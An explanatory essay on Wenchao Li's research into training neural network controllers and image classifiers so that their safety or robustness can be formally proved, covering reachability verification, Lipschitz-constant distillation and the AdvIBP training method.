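# Wenchao Li on training neural controllers to be verifiable and repairable

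## Why a neural controller is hard to verify, and what Li proposes

Wenchao Li is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Boston University, where he directs the Dependable Computing Laboratory. He trained in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to establish what a program or circuit can and cannot do. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2013 under Sanjit Seshia, with a thesis on specification mining (inferring formal requirements from a system's behaviour). Li says his research aims to build safe and trustworthy autonomous systems, and much of it concerns neural networks that control machines. With his students and outside collaborators, he has argued that engineers should train such a network so that its safety can be proved, instead of looking for a proof only after training it.

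### The verification problem

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and heading of a car, and outputs a control action, such as a steering command. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Two common activations are ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve whose output lies between -1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs suit some purpose, such as imitating an expert driver.

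A neural controller and the physical system it controls, such as a car, form a closed-loop system. At regular intervals the controller reads the car's state and sets a command, which stays in effect until the next reading. A slightly wrong command therefore changes every later input to the controller, and its effect may only become visible many readings later.

In 2019, Fan, Huang and colleagues studied what engineers call the reach-avoid question in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. Given a set of starting states, a target region and some obstacles, does every run of the closed-loop system reach the target and avoid the obstacles within a fixed time? Checking every run is difficult because even a small starting region contains infinitely many states, and simulation can test only some of them.

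A verifier works instead with the reachable set, the set of all states the closed-loop system can enter from the given starting states. In general, this set cannot be computed exactly. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that the problem is undecidable even for linear hybrid systems, which combine simple continuous motion with discrete switches. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can enter and may also contain states it cannot. If the over-approximation never touches an obstacle, no real run does. If it lies wholly inside the target at some moment before the deadline, every run reaches the target in time.

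But if the over-approximation does touch an obstacle, the verifier returns "Unknown", because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never enter. The verifier has then found neither a proof of safety nor a fault. Settling the question requires a tighter over-approximation or an actual run that crashes.

Fan and colleagues ran into this situation with a simulated car. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, to steer the car along a corridor, around a square obstacle and into a target region at the fortieth control step. They then ran ReachNN, a verifier built by the same group. After 13 hours it returned "Unknown", because the over-approximation overlapped the forbidden region at the fifteenth step. Yet the controller behaved as intended in simulations from randomly chosen starting states. These simulations don't prove the controller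 safe, since a bad starting state could lie between the ones they tried, but the failure to verify it more likely came from the over-approximation than from the controller.

### How an over-approximation grows

The problem appears even in a system whose state is a single number x. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller outputs u = -0.5x, so each step halves the state. From any starting point in [-1, 1], the system is within [-0.5, 0.5] after one step and within about 0.001 of zero after ten.

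Suppose a verifier keeps only the range of u. For x in [-1, 1], it correctly computes that u lies in [-0.5, 0.5]. It then adds the two intervals as if any x could occur with any u, including x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller's output at x = 1 is -0.5. The sum is [-1.5, 1.5]. Each later step multiplies the interval by 1.5 again, so after ten steps it reaches about plus or minus 57.7. This result is sound, because the computed set contains the true one, but it is useless. If the target were the region within 0.1 of zero, the system would be there by the fourth step, but this verifier would never prove it.

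The remedy is to keep track of how u depends on x. Chen and colleagues call this functional over-approximation. The verifier replaces the network with a simpler formula, usually a polynomial, and an interval that bounds the error of the replacement. This generally takes more computation than finding a range, but the error accumulates more slowly. In the example, the obvious polynomial is -0.5x. If the true command can differ from it by at most e, a set from -r to r becomes one from -(0.5r + e) to 0.5r + e. The accuracy of this bound depends on how small the verifier can make e.

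Here a property of the network itself comes in. The Lipschitz constant of a function, written L, is a bound on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input:

|f(x) - f(x′)| ≤ L |x - x′| for all x and x′.

The function -0.5x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. A network with a large constant may be steep in places, and a verifier must allow for this wherever it has not evaluated the network. ReachNN compares the polynomial with the network at sample points and adds an allowance for how much the network's output could vary between them. With one state variable, and the interval from -r to r cut into p pieces, the allowance is 2rL/p, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

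Suppose that the network agrees with -0.5x at every sample point, so that e consists only of this allowance. Each step then multiplies the computed set by 0.5 + 2L/p. With 100 pieces and L = 0.5, the factor is 0.51, which is close to the true value. With 100 pieces and L = 50, it is 1.5, and the verifier does no better than the one that ignored the dependence. More sample points would lower the factor, but each additional state variable multiplies the number of points and the running time. The controller with L = 50 may still behave well, because the verifier uses an upper bound on the network's steepness, and a high bound doesn't imply bad steering.

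### The argument for verification during training

Neither of the two main papers sets out Li's position as a formal argument, but the steps are easy to assemble from them:

1. Safety-critical uses of neural networks need proof that the system is safe.
2. Whether a proof succeeds depends on properties of the network as well as on the verifier.
3. Training can control those properties.
4. So verification should shape training.

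In the ethics statement of *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, Fan and Li (2021) write that wide adoption of deep learning depends on trustworthiness, which in turn depends on "the ability to assess and demonstrate the safety ...". Li repeated the point almost word for word in a March 2022 Boston University feature, *Wenchao Li*, and added that guarantees of reliability were still lacking. A long record of safe driving can help demonstrate safety without proving it, but neural networks call for proof because they are sensitive to small changes in their input. Li (2023) notes in *Building Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* that a small error in the estimated state can significantly change a neural controller's output, so a test at one state is weak evidence about nearby states.

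Proof has limits, however, because it concerns a mathematical model of the car, and a real car may depart from the model. Someone must also define safe behaviour exactly, which is easy enough for a corridor with a square obstacle but much harder in general. Li lists the precise meaning of "trustworthiness" among the open questions of his research. Chen and colleagues, including Li, also concede that researchers may have to settle for statistical rather than deterministic guarantees when vehicles use neural networks for perception, because the inputs have so many dimensions. Demanding proof is therefore most realistic for small controllers that take only a few numbers as input.

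Fan and colleagues directly tested the claim that the network matters as well as the verifier. They trained several networks with different Lipschitz constants to imitate the same optimal controller for a simple two-variable system, then ran three verifiers on them. ReachNN proved that the system reached its target when the constant was about 9, but returned "Unknown" when it was 100 or 390. Verisig, a verifier for tanh networks that makes no explicit use of the Lipschitz constant, also lost precision sooner as the constant rose. Sherlock, which handles ReLU networks, succeeded every time, and its computed sets hardly grew.

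The Sherlock result is a weaker exception than it looks, because the largest Lipschitz constant among the networks it was tested on was about 94, compared with roughly 400 for the other two verifiers. Still, it is a reason not to equate "easy to verify" with "small Lipschitz constant", since what makes a network easy for one verifier may matter little for another. Fan and colleagues say their framework would also work with a different measure of how hard a network is to verify.

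Training can control a network's Lipschitz constant because the weight matrices, which training adjusts, determine a bound on it. For a layer with ReLU or tanh activations, the norm of the weight matrix (the most by which the matrix can stretch an input) is a Lipschitz constant of the layer. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound for the whole network, so two layers with norms 2 and 3 give a network with a constant of at most 6. But a controller that has to turn sharply needs its output to change quickly with its input, so lowering the constant too far would make it drive badly. Fan and colleagues deal with this conflict by training a second network to imitate the first while lowering the second network's constant.

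They call the conclusion a "paradigm shift" from the usual practice of starting verification only after the design is complete. As far as they knew, nobody had used knowledge about verification to guide the training of a neural controller in a closed loop. In related work, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama had already extracted decision trees from trained networks because trees are easier to verify, but that approach suits controllers that choose from a short list of actions, not ones that output a continuous steering angle.

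Frequent proof failures are also a reason to build better verifiers, and Li's group has done that too. Chen and colleagues report that ReachNN*, a successor to ReachNN that runs the sampling on graphics processors, was 7 to 422 times as efficient as ReachNN on a set of benchmarks. ReachNN* can also retrain the controller, so the two approaches are compatible. Changing the training is justified even as verifiers improve, provided that some useful controllers remain too hard to verify and that retraining is less of a burden than the extra computation or going without a proof.

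### Later statements of the view

Li has kept to this position. In a 2023 chapter, Chen, Li and eight co-authors observe that most verification techniques analyse systems after training, and say it is more desirable for the systems to be "correct-by-construction". They also argue, as the 2019 paper did not, that the computing power and data that drive machine learning could help scale up verification and train networks that are provably correct. The chapter also describes a more literal version of the idea, which Yixuan Wang, Qi Zhu and others developed without Li. In their method, the verifier computes the reachable set during training, and the set's distance from the target and from the unsafe region determines how the controller changes next. This method uses the verifier's own output, whereas the Lipschitz constant is only a proxy for how hard the controller is to verify.

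In 2024, Li won a five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation for a related project on imitation learning, in which a machine learns from expert demonstrations. According to Stanton, in *BU ENG Researcher Wenchao Li Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award*, Li wants formal specifications to guide the learning alongside the demonstrations. An expert can state a safety requirement far more easily than show every way of violating it, which might mean crashing an expensive vehicle hundreds of times. The specifications help define what the machine should learn, but whether anyone can prove that it has learned this is a separate question.

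In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2022), like Li, advocate building verification into training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) has the same goal.

The two papers at the centre of Li's case each carry out only part of the programme. The 2019 method uses a second round of training, after the original controller already exists. It can therefore be applied to a third party's controller even if nobody kept the training data, but verification plays no part in the original design. Fan and Li's 2021 method brings verification into the main training process by penalising a network according to bounds on its worst-case error. However, they tested it only on image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Unlike a classifier's labels, a controller's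 commands affect the inputs it receives next. Neither paper trains a neural controller from the start so that a verifier can prove the closed-loop system safe.

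## Retraining a controller so that it is easier to verify

Fan and colleagues presented their method in 2019 at ICCAD, a conference on computer-aided design. When a verifier cannot handle a controller, the method replaces the controller with a second network that behaves similarly but has a smaller Lipschitz constant. They lowered that constant because of how verifiers at the time treated neural networks.

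### How Verisig, Sherlock and ReachNN treat the network

Programs such as Flow* can compute bounds on the motion of a physical system that obeys known differential equations. Verisig, Sherlock and ReachNN build on such programs and differ in how they represent the neural network for those programs.

Verisig turns the network into differential equations, so the network and the car form one hybrid system that existing tools can analyse. This works for tanh and for the sigmoid (a similar S-shaped curve between 0 and 1), because the height of either curve at a point determines its slope there. Verisig cannot handle ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The hybrid system can also become prohibitively large, as Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) note in *ReachNN*. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods of translating networks for Flow*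 often produced large over-approximation errors.

Sherlock accepts only ReLU networks, which are made of flat pieces joined at their edges. It fits a polynomial to the network, then solves an optimisation problem to find how far the two can differ. This search uses the flat pieces directly, so it needs no general bound on how steep the network is.

ReachNN accepts any network with a finite Lipschitz constant, including one that mixes activation functions. It approximates the network with a Bernstein polynomial, which depends only on the network's outputs at a regular grid of points. This makes ReachNN general, but it also means that ReachNN ignores most of the network's structure and must rely on the Lipschitz constant L to bound the error between grid points.

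### ReachNN's error bound

Suppose the controller reads m state variables, and the current set of states fits in a box whose side j runs from l_j to u_j. ReachNN cuts side j into p_j equal parts, which divides the box into many small ones. It evaluates the network κ and the polynomial P at the centre c_k of each small box. The error anywhere in the large box is then at most

ε = L √( Σ_j ((u_j − l_j)/p_j)² ) + max_k |P(c_k) − κ(c_k)|.

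The second term is the largest error at the centre of any small box. The first term bounds how much the error can grow away from the centres, and the square root in it is the length of a box's diagonal. No point lies more than half a diagonal from the centre of its box, so the network's output there differs from its output at the centre by at most L times half the diagonal. The polynomial also has Lipschitz constant L, and its output can change by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the error can grow by at most L times the whole diagonal.

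With two state variables, a box with sides of 0.1, and a first term of at most 0.01, each side needs 0.1 × √2 × L/0.01 parts, rounded up. This is 133 parts, or 17,689 samples, when L = 9.34, and 5,516 parts, or about 30 million samples, when L = 390. With three state variables, as for the car, the same two networks need about 4.3 million and 308 billion samples. ReachNN must repeat the calculation at every control step.

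Most of the error bound can be allowance rather than real error. On the starting region of one benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that the polynomial differed from a ReLU controller by about 10⁻¹², and from tanh and sigmoid controllers by about 10⁻⁴, but ReachNN used error bounds between 0.009 and 0.02 for these controllers. Huang and colleagues also give a bound that needs no samples, but it too is proportional to L and is usually much looser. For a cubic polynomial on the box above, with L = 9.34, this bound is 0.38.

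L is itself only an upper bound on the network's steepness, calculated by multiplying the layers' constants. (A sigmoid layer's constant is a quarter of its weight matrix's norm, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.) The bound can be very loose. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. With ReLU in between, each input comes out either unchanged or as zero, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100. ReachNN tightens the bound by working out which inputs can reach each neuron and using the steepest slope in that range. Retraining can therefore help ReachNN by making the network less steep or by making the bound on its steepness tighter.

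### Teacher and student

Huang and colleagues had already tried retraining in the ReachNN paper. Their ReLU controller for a pendulum on a cart had L = 874.5, and ReachNN's error bound became too large by the tenth control step. They trained a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs and added a penalty of λL to its loss, where λ is a fixed weight. The new network had L = 14.7, and ReachNN's sets became much tighter. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the networks also had different shapes. The old one had five layers, four of them only one or two neurons wide, and the new one had three layers of 50 neurons each.

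Fan and colleagues kept the idea but replaced the fixed weight λ. They argue that a good value of λ is hard to find, and that it is hard to tell whether L could be reduced further without making the imitation worse. Their method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, is trained to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so in principle it could copy the teacher exactly. The method doesn't need the teacher's training data, because it samples states at random and computes the teacher's output for each.

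The student is trained on two losses. The imitation loss is the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The Lipschitz loss is (L − L_target)², where the user chooses the target, and a target of zero means making L as small as possible. Each loss has a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises that loss fastest. Ordinary training takes a small step against a single gradient. This method combines two, g_loss for imitation and g_lip for the Lipschitz constant, in a way that depends on whether their directions agree.

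**When the gradients agree** (their dot product is positive), the method calculates the step by projecting their average onto the bisector of the angle between them. Suppose g_loss = (1, 0) and g_lip = (3, 4). Their average, (2, 2), is closer in direction to the longer gradient, but the projection gives (2.4, 1.2), which makes the same angle with both. The relative lengths of the gradients therefore don't affect the direction of the step.

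**When they conflict** (the dot product is negative), the method removes from g_loss the part that works against the Lipschitz loss:

g = g_loss − (g_loss · g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²) g_lip.

With g_loss = (1, 0) and g_lip = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the squared norm of g_lip is 2, so g = (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g_lip. A small enough step against g improves the imitation and leaves the Lipschitz constant almost unchanged.

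**When they conflict but the imitation is already good enough**, priority switches to the Lipschitz constant. The two gradients trade places in the formula:

g = g_lip − (g_lip · g_loss / ‖g_loss‖²) g_loss.

The same two gradients now give (0, 1), which lowers L and leaves the imitation loss almost unchanged. Without this switch, the method would keep reducing the imitation loss long after it had met the tolerance. Fan and colleagues also vary the tolerance randomly between 0.5 and 1.5 times its set value to keep training from getting stuck.

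The paper's projection formulas divide by the gradient's norm instead of the norm squared, which is correct only when the gradient has length 1. In the example, the printed formula gives about (0.29, 0.71), which is not perpendicular to g_lip. The printed algorithm also adds the final step to the weights, although a descent method should subtract it. These look like errors in the write-up, since the text and diagrams describe true projections. Fan and Li later reused the rule to train image classifiers.

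### The experiments

The two-variable test from the previous section motivated the method. In that test, ReachNN's proof for L = 9.34 took 1,063 seconds. With L = 390, ReachNN had reached only the fifth step after 13 hours, and the run ended because it was taking too long. Verisig failed at step 22 with L = 11.3, at step 14 with L = 100 and at step 5 with L = 400. Sherlock took 6 seconds for each of L = 8.3, 50 and 93.6.

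The main case study is the car in the corridor from the previous section. It is a Dubins car, a standard model that moves at constant speed and can only change its heading. Fan and colleagues trained the original controller, the teacher, on 1.3 million examples of optimal steering. The students learned from 100,000 new queries to the teacher at each iteration instead of from these examples, with an imitation tolerance of 0.05. One student reached its target of L = 100, while the other, which had a target of zero, ended at 13.1. Fan and colleagues gave Verisig a second set of networks that used only tanh.

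| Verifier | L | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 244.3 (original) | Unknown at step 15 | 13 hours |
| ReachNN | 100.0 | Unknown at step 34 | 13,765 s |
| ReachNN | 13.1 | Proved safe, target reached at step 40 | 4,657 s |
| Verisig | 348.6 (original) | Unknown at step 6 | 15 s |
| Verisig | 150.4 | Unknown at step 14 | 12 s |
| Verisig | 17.1 | Unknown at step 18 | 12 s |

ReachNN failed after 13 hours on the original controller but completed a proof for the retrained one in about 78 minutes. Verisig still failed on the retrained controller, though later than on the original. Fan and colleagues suggest that a larger constant may activate more neurons and so give Verisig a larger hybrid system to analyse, but they did not test this.

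### What the experiments establish

Li's case for verification during training assumes that whether a proof succeeds depends on the network as well as the verifier, and that training can control the relevant property of the network. The car study supports both assumptions. ReachNN, the car and the architecture stayed the same, and the proof succeeded only for the student with the smallest constant, which training had cut to about a nineteenth of the original.

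The three controllers steer differently, so their true reachable sets also differ, and the smoother controller may simply keep the car's possible paths closer together. Fan and colleagues argue that the other tools' computed sets grew with L because of over-approximation, since Sherlock's hardly grew. But they ran Sherlock only on ReLU networks, Verisig only on tanh networks, and ReachNN only on networks that mixed the two. This evidence is indirect because they did not run Sherlock on the controllers for which the other tools failed.

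One objection is that the proof covers only the student, so the teacher remains unverified. Fan and colleagues reply that only the student will drive the car. I think this is a good answer if the owner is free to replace the controller, because a safe replacement is better than an exact copy of an unproven original. But the student must then be judged as a controller in its own right. If a tolerance of 0.05 is a mean squared error, it allows a typical steering error of about 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the error in a particular state could be larger.

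The student turned more slowly than the original and passed closer to the square obstacle. This does not matter in the model, where no run touches the obstacle. On a real road, where the car departs from the model, the original's wider clearance might matter more than the student's proof. The method has no term that rewards clearance, although a user could use the verifier to prove safety with a larger obstacle.

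Someone who needs assurance about the teacher would have to bound how far its output can differ from the student's. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, calculate such a bound for a small random network and a compressed version of it. Further distillation on the inputs with the largest differences cut the bound from 0.107 to 0.069. A proof for the student would also cover the teacher if the verifier added this bound to the student's output as a margin of error at every step. But calculating the bound requires analysing the teacher, which is the network that was hard to verify in the first place.

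A single case study is weak evidence for a general method. In a later paper, *ReachNN\**, Fan, Huang and colleagues added distillation to their verifier as an option and tried it on more systems. In one example with an obstacle, ReachNN\* ran for 12,718 seconds and returned "Unknown". It found a proof in 103 seconds after the controller was retrained. The result had been "Unknown" for two of the twelve controllers in the paper's main comparison, and ReachNN\* proved that the retrained versions of both reached their targets.

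Retraining also saved time on two controllers that ReachNN* could already verify. Verification time fell from 1,126 to 12 seconds for one and from 1,410 to 674 seconds for the other. These times exclude distillation, which took 245 seconds on average, but both totals are lower than before even when it is included. These results make it less likely that the car study's result was luck, but they cover only systems with at most four state variables and a verifier whose running time depends directly on L.

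### Other ways to make a network easier to verify

Others had changed networks to make them easier to verify before Fan and colleagues did. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues replaced the network with a decision tree, as mentioned earlier. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers so that fewer ReLUs could switch between zero and positive when the input changed slightly. An exact verifier must consider two cases for each ReLU that might switch, so having fewer of them shortens the search. Like the Lipschitz penalty, this method changes the network internally, but it targets a different verifier and does not involve a closed loop.

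The most similar method is network refactoring. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also uses distillation, but first makes the network smaller by removing layers or neurons. One example is DAVE-2, a network of 82,669 neurons that steers a car from camera images. The verifier Neurify ran for about 20,000 seconds on each property and still returned "Unknown". A version with 161 neurons took 30 seconds, but its mean squared error relative to the original was 0.062. A version with 74,045 neurons took 5,000 seconds, with an error of 0.008. Refactoring trades accuracy for a smaller network, whereas Fan and colleagues keep the size and trade accuracy for smoothness. Shriver and colleagues also check only properties of the network itself, such as whether similar images lead to similar steering, and not where the car ends up.

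### Whether better verifiers make retraining unnecessary

Li's group and its collaborators soon built a verifier that does not need the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) passes a polynomial and an error interval through the network one layer at a time. Each activation is a function of a single number, so POLAR can approximate it without sampling every combination of state variables. For ReLU, it has an exact formula for the error and needs no samples. It also tracks how later layers transform the errors, instead of enclosing them in a new, larger box at every layer.

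POLAR proved in 25 seconds, without retraining, that a tanh controller reached its target on a benchmark where ReachNN* returned "Unknown". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used POLAR's successor, *POLAR-Express*, to verify tanh controllers on both of the benchmarks where ReachNN* had needed retraining, in under two seconds each. They write that layer-by-layer methods have superseded tools that sample the whole network. For these small systems, a better verifier made it possible to verify the controllers without retraining them.

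Neither paper tests whether POLAR would benefit from a smaller Lipschitz constant. Some benefit is plausible, because each layer's weights multiply the error from the previous layer. The ARCH-COMP competition, which compares verification tools on shared benchmarks, measures progress in verification but does not isolate the effect of retraining. POLAR entered its category for neural controllers in 2022, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites a report from the 2025 round.

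Training has more room to help with larger systems, which are harder to verify. POLAR-Express needed about nine minutes for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and all six rival tools failed on the same problem. Wang and colleagues concede that current techniques still scale poorly to many dimensions. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for reachability methods of this kind at hundreds of neurons. It leaves a planner with millions of neurons unverified and adds a small, verified controller that keeps the vehicle close to the planned path. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also finds that proofs become harder to obtain as controllers grow.

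*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* provides the best evidence that training can help a verifier that does not sample. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett used CROWN, a fast verifier that encloses a network's output between linear functions. CROWN computes the reachable sets at every training step, and the loss penalises sets that are large, overlap an obstacle or lie far from the goal. The researchers trained two controllers for a simple wheeled vehicle, one with a heavy penalty on set size and one with a light penalty. The two vehicles behaved almost identically in simulation, but CROWN's sets were much tighter for the controller trained with the heavy penalty. A difference in behaviour can hardly explain this result, so it supports the claim that proofs depend on the network more cleanly than the comparison with Sherlock does.

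This method, like that of Yixuan Wang, Qi Zhu and others in the previous section, trains the controller on the verifier's output. The penalty makes unsafe sets less likely but does not rule them out, so the finished controller still has to be checked. Training also depends on one verifier, and a network trained with CROWN may not work well with another tool.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends the idea to learned models of the physical system as well as controllers. Its tool, DiffReach, combines CROWN with the kind of polynomial enclosure that POLAR uses and runs many calculations at once on graphics processors. Shen and Chou tested it on quadrotors and on robots that push objects, including real hardware, and in systems with up to 72 dimensions. They write that engineers still typically apply reachability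 analysis after training, which can mean repeated rounds of training, failed proof and retraining.

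## Adversarial training and provable robustness

Fan and Li presented their 2021 paper on image classifiers at AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference. An image classifier has no closed loop to analyse, so verification only requires showing that small changes to an image cannot change its label.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Fan and Li allow every pixel to change by up to ε (in the previous section, ε was ReachNN's error bound). On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, they test ε up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 means 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

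In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a perturbation of each training image that raises the loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed image with the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs the image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and usually finds perturbations that raise the loss more. Adversarial training produces empirical robustness, which means that the network withstands the attacks that someone has tried. Provable robustness requires a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label. It is usually measured by verified error, the share of test images for which a verifier could not prove a correct and robust answer, including images on which the network is robust but the verifier failed.

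Two networks can be about equally robust under attack but differ greatly in how much of that robustness a verifier can prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network on MNIST with PGD attacks at ε = 0.3, and it labelled 93.83% of test images correctly under attack. Their verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and could not prove the network robust on any of them. A second network, trained for provable robustness, scored 94.30% under attack, and its verified error, the share of images on which it could not be proved both correct and robust, was 6.20%.

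### Two bounds on the worst case

The loss depends on the network's margins, the amounts by which the correct label's score exceeds each of the other scores. With margins m₁, m₂ and so on, it is log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), which falls as the margins grow. A robust network needs a low loss under the worst allowed perturbation. Computing that worst-case loss exactly is intractable for large networks, but it lies between two numbers that are easier to compute:

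attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified bound.

The attack loss is the loss on the altered image that an attack found, and a stronger attack might have found an image with a higher loss. For the certified bound, a verifier calculates a lower bound on each margin, and the formula turns these lower bounds into a loss.

Suppose there are two labels, and the margin is 2 on the attacked image and 1 under the true worst perturbation, but the verifier can prove only that the margin never falls below −1. The attack loss is then 0.13, the true worst-case loss is 0.31 and the certified bound on the loss is 1.31. Training might raise the margin on the attacked image to 3, which cuts the attack loss to 0.05, without changing the true worst case, which occurs at a different perturbation. Or it might raise the verifier's lower bound on the margin from −1 to 0 while the true worst margin drops from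 1 to 0.5. The certified bound on the loss would then improve from 1.31 to 0.69, but the true worst-case loss would worsen from 0.31 to 0.47. Only a very low certified bound forces the other two losses down. Fan and Li note that minimising the bound alone is unstable and hard to tune.

### Interval bound propagation

Their bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the limits in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. If a lies in [0, 1] and b in [0, 2], then 2a − 3b lies between 2×0 − 3×2 = −6 and 2×1 − 3×0 = 2. At each ReLU, IBP applies the function to both limits. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is fast enough to repeat at every training step.

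IBP can be loose even on a tiny network. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its true range is [0, 1]. IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and adds the two ranges to get [0, 2], although the two ReLUs can never both equal 1. As *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes, interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between a layer's inputs.

Training can remove this looseness, but a network with tight bounds is not necessarily a good one. Fan and Li give the extreme case of a ReLU network with only positive weights. No neuron's output can decrease when an input increases, so all the neurons reach their upper limits at the same input, and IBP computes the exact range of each output. But such a network can represent very few functions. It cannot compute |x|, for example, because |x| decreases as x rises towards zero. A small gap between empirical and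 provable robustness therefore does not show that a network is good, since a classifier that labels every MNIST image "7" has no gap but is wrong about 90% of the time.

Mao and colleagues later found a similar pattern in practice. They estimated how close IBP's ranges came to the best possible ones in networks trained with several methods. At small ε, the networks with the lowest verified error had the loosest IBP ranges. At large ε, they found no clear relationship.

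### How AdvIBP works

Fan and Li argue for reducing the attack loss and the IBP loss together because the true loss lies between them. Earlier methods combined the IBP loss with the ordinary loss on unaltered images, using weights that researchers chose by hand and changed on a schedule. Fan and Li's method, AdvIBP, replaces the ordinary loss with the attack loss and calculates the weights automatically.

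After a warm-up on clean and then attacked images, ε rises gradually from zero to its target. For each batch of images, AdvIBP does the following:

1. It attacks every image with FGSM from a random starting point and computes the attack loss.
2. It runs IBP on the same images and computes the IBP loss.
3. It compares running averages of the two losses' past gradients. If they agree, it takes a step that should reduce both losses, using the bisector rule from the 2019 paper.
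4. If they conflict, it gives one loss priority and uses the projection rule to reduce that loss while leaving the other almost unchanged.

The strength of the attack decides which loss gets priority. AdvIBP measures it with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

c = ε‖g‖₁ − (x_adv − x) · g,

where x is the original image, x_adv is the attacked one, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image's pixels, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of g's entries. This estimates how much more the loss would rise if the attack moved to the best point still allowed. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 0.1 and g = (3, −1). An attack that raised both pixels by 0.1 scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because it moved the second pixel the wrong way. Lowering that pixel instead gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

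A low score means a strong attack, whose loss is probably close to the true loss. AdvIBP therefore gives priority to the attack loss when the score is low and to the IBP loss when the score is above a threshold. The threshold falls to zero during training, so the attack loss dominates early, when IBP's loose bounds could destabilise training, and the IBP loss dominates later. But FOSC only uses the slope at the attacked image, so an attack stuck at a local maximum of the loss scores zero even if another perturbation would produce a much higher loss.

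AdvIBP uses running averages to remove a statistical bias. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and if the same batch also sets the weight, the two errors are linked. Suppose the gradient estimate is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the weight is one divided by that estimate. The weighted gradient is then always 1, but if the weights were independent, it would average 4/3, the product of the average weight (2/3) and the average gradient (2). AdvIBP calculates its weights only from earlier batches to make them independent of the current gradient, but the separation is incomplete. When the averages conflict, the FOSC score that decides the priority comes from the current batch.

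### The two theorems

Fan and Li prove one result for when the gradients agree and another for when they conflict and the attack is weak. They don't cover conflicts with a strong attack. Both results assume that the losses change smoothly with the network's weights and that the loss locally has a single peak among the allowed perturbations.

When the gradients agree, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the true worst-case loss over T training steps. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The other is proportional to the largest FOSC score of the attacks and doesn't shrink with more training. With strong enough attacks, training therefore approaches a point where the true loss is nearly flat. The loss can still be high there, and the theorem doesn't bound verified error.

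The theorem for conflicting gradients concerns the IBP loss and is weaker. Its bound also contains a factor of 1/√T, but the published version multiplies this by a sum over all T steps. That sum grows at least as fast as T, so the printed bound grows with training. The last step of the proof appears to give an average instead of a sum, in which case the bound would shrink as long as the IBP loss stayed bounded. Fan and Li concede that the IBP loss "is not guaranteed to converge" but say their training process keeps it under control in practice.

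### The 2021 results

Fan and Li trained convolutional networks of three sizes and used IBP to measure verified error. Their baseline had the same warm-up as AdvIBP but gave the two losses fixed, equal weights. They also compared AdvIBP with two leading methods of the time. CROWN-IBP tightens IBP's bound on the final output with CROWN's linear bounds early in training, then switches to IBP alone. COLT, by Balunović and Vechev, trains the network layer by layer on attacks on its internal values. The table gives the percentage of verified error for the largest network. COLT's figures come from a different network and a more precise verifier, and CROWN-IBP's figure at 2/255 was computed with CROWN.

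| Test | Equal weights | AdvIBP | CROWN-IBP | COLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 12.09 | 8.23 | 6.68 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 51.66 | 46.03 | 39.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.78 | 66.57 | 66.94 | 72.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | – | 76.05 | 76.80 | – |

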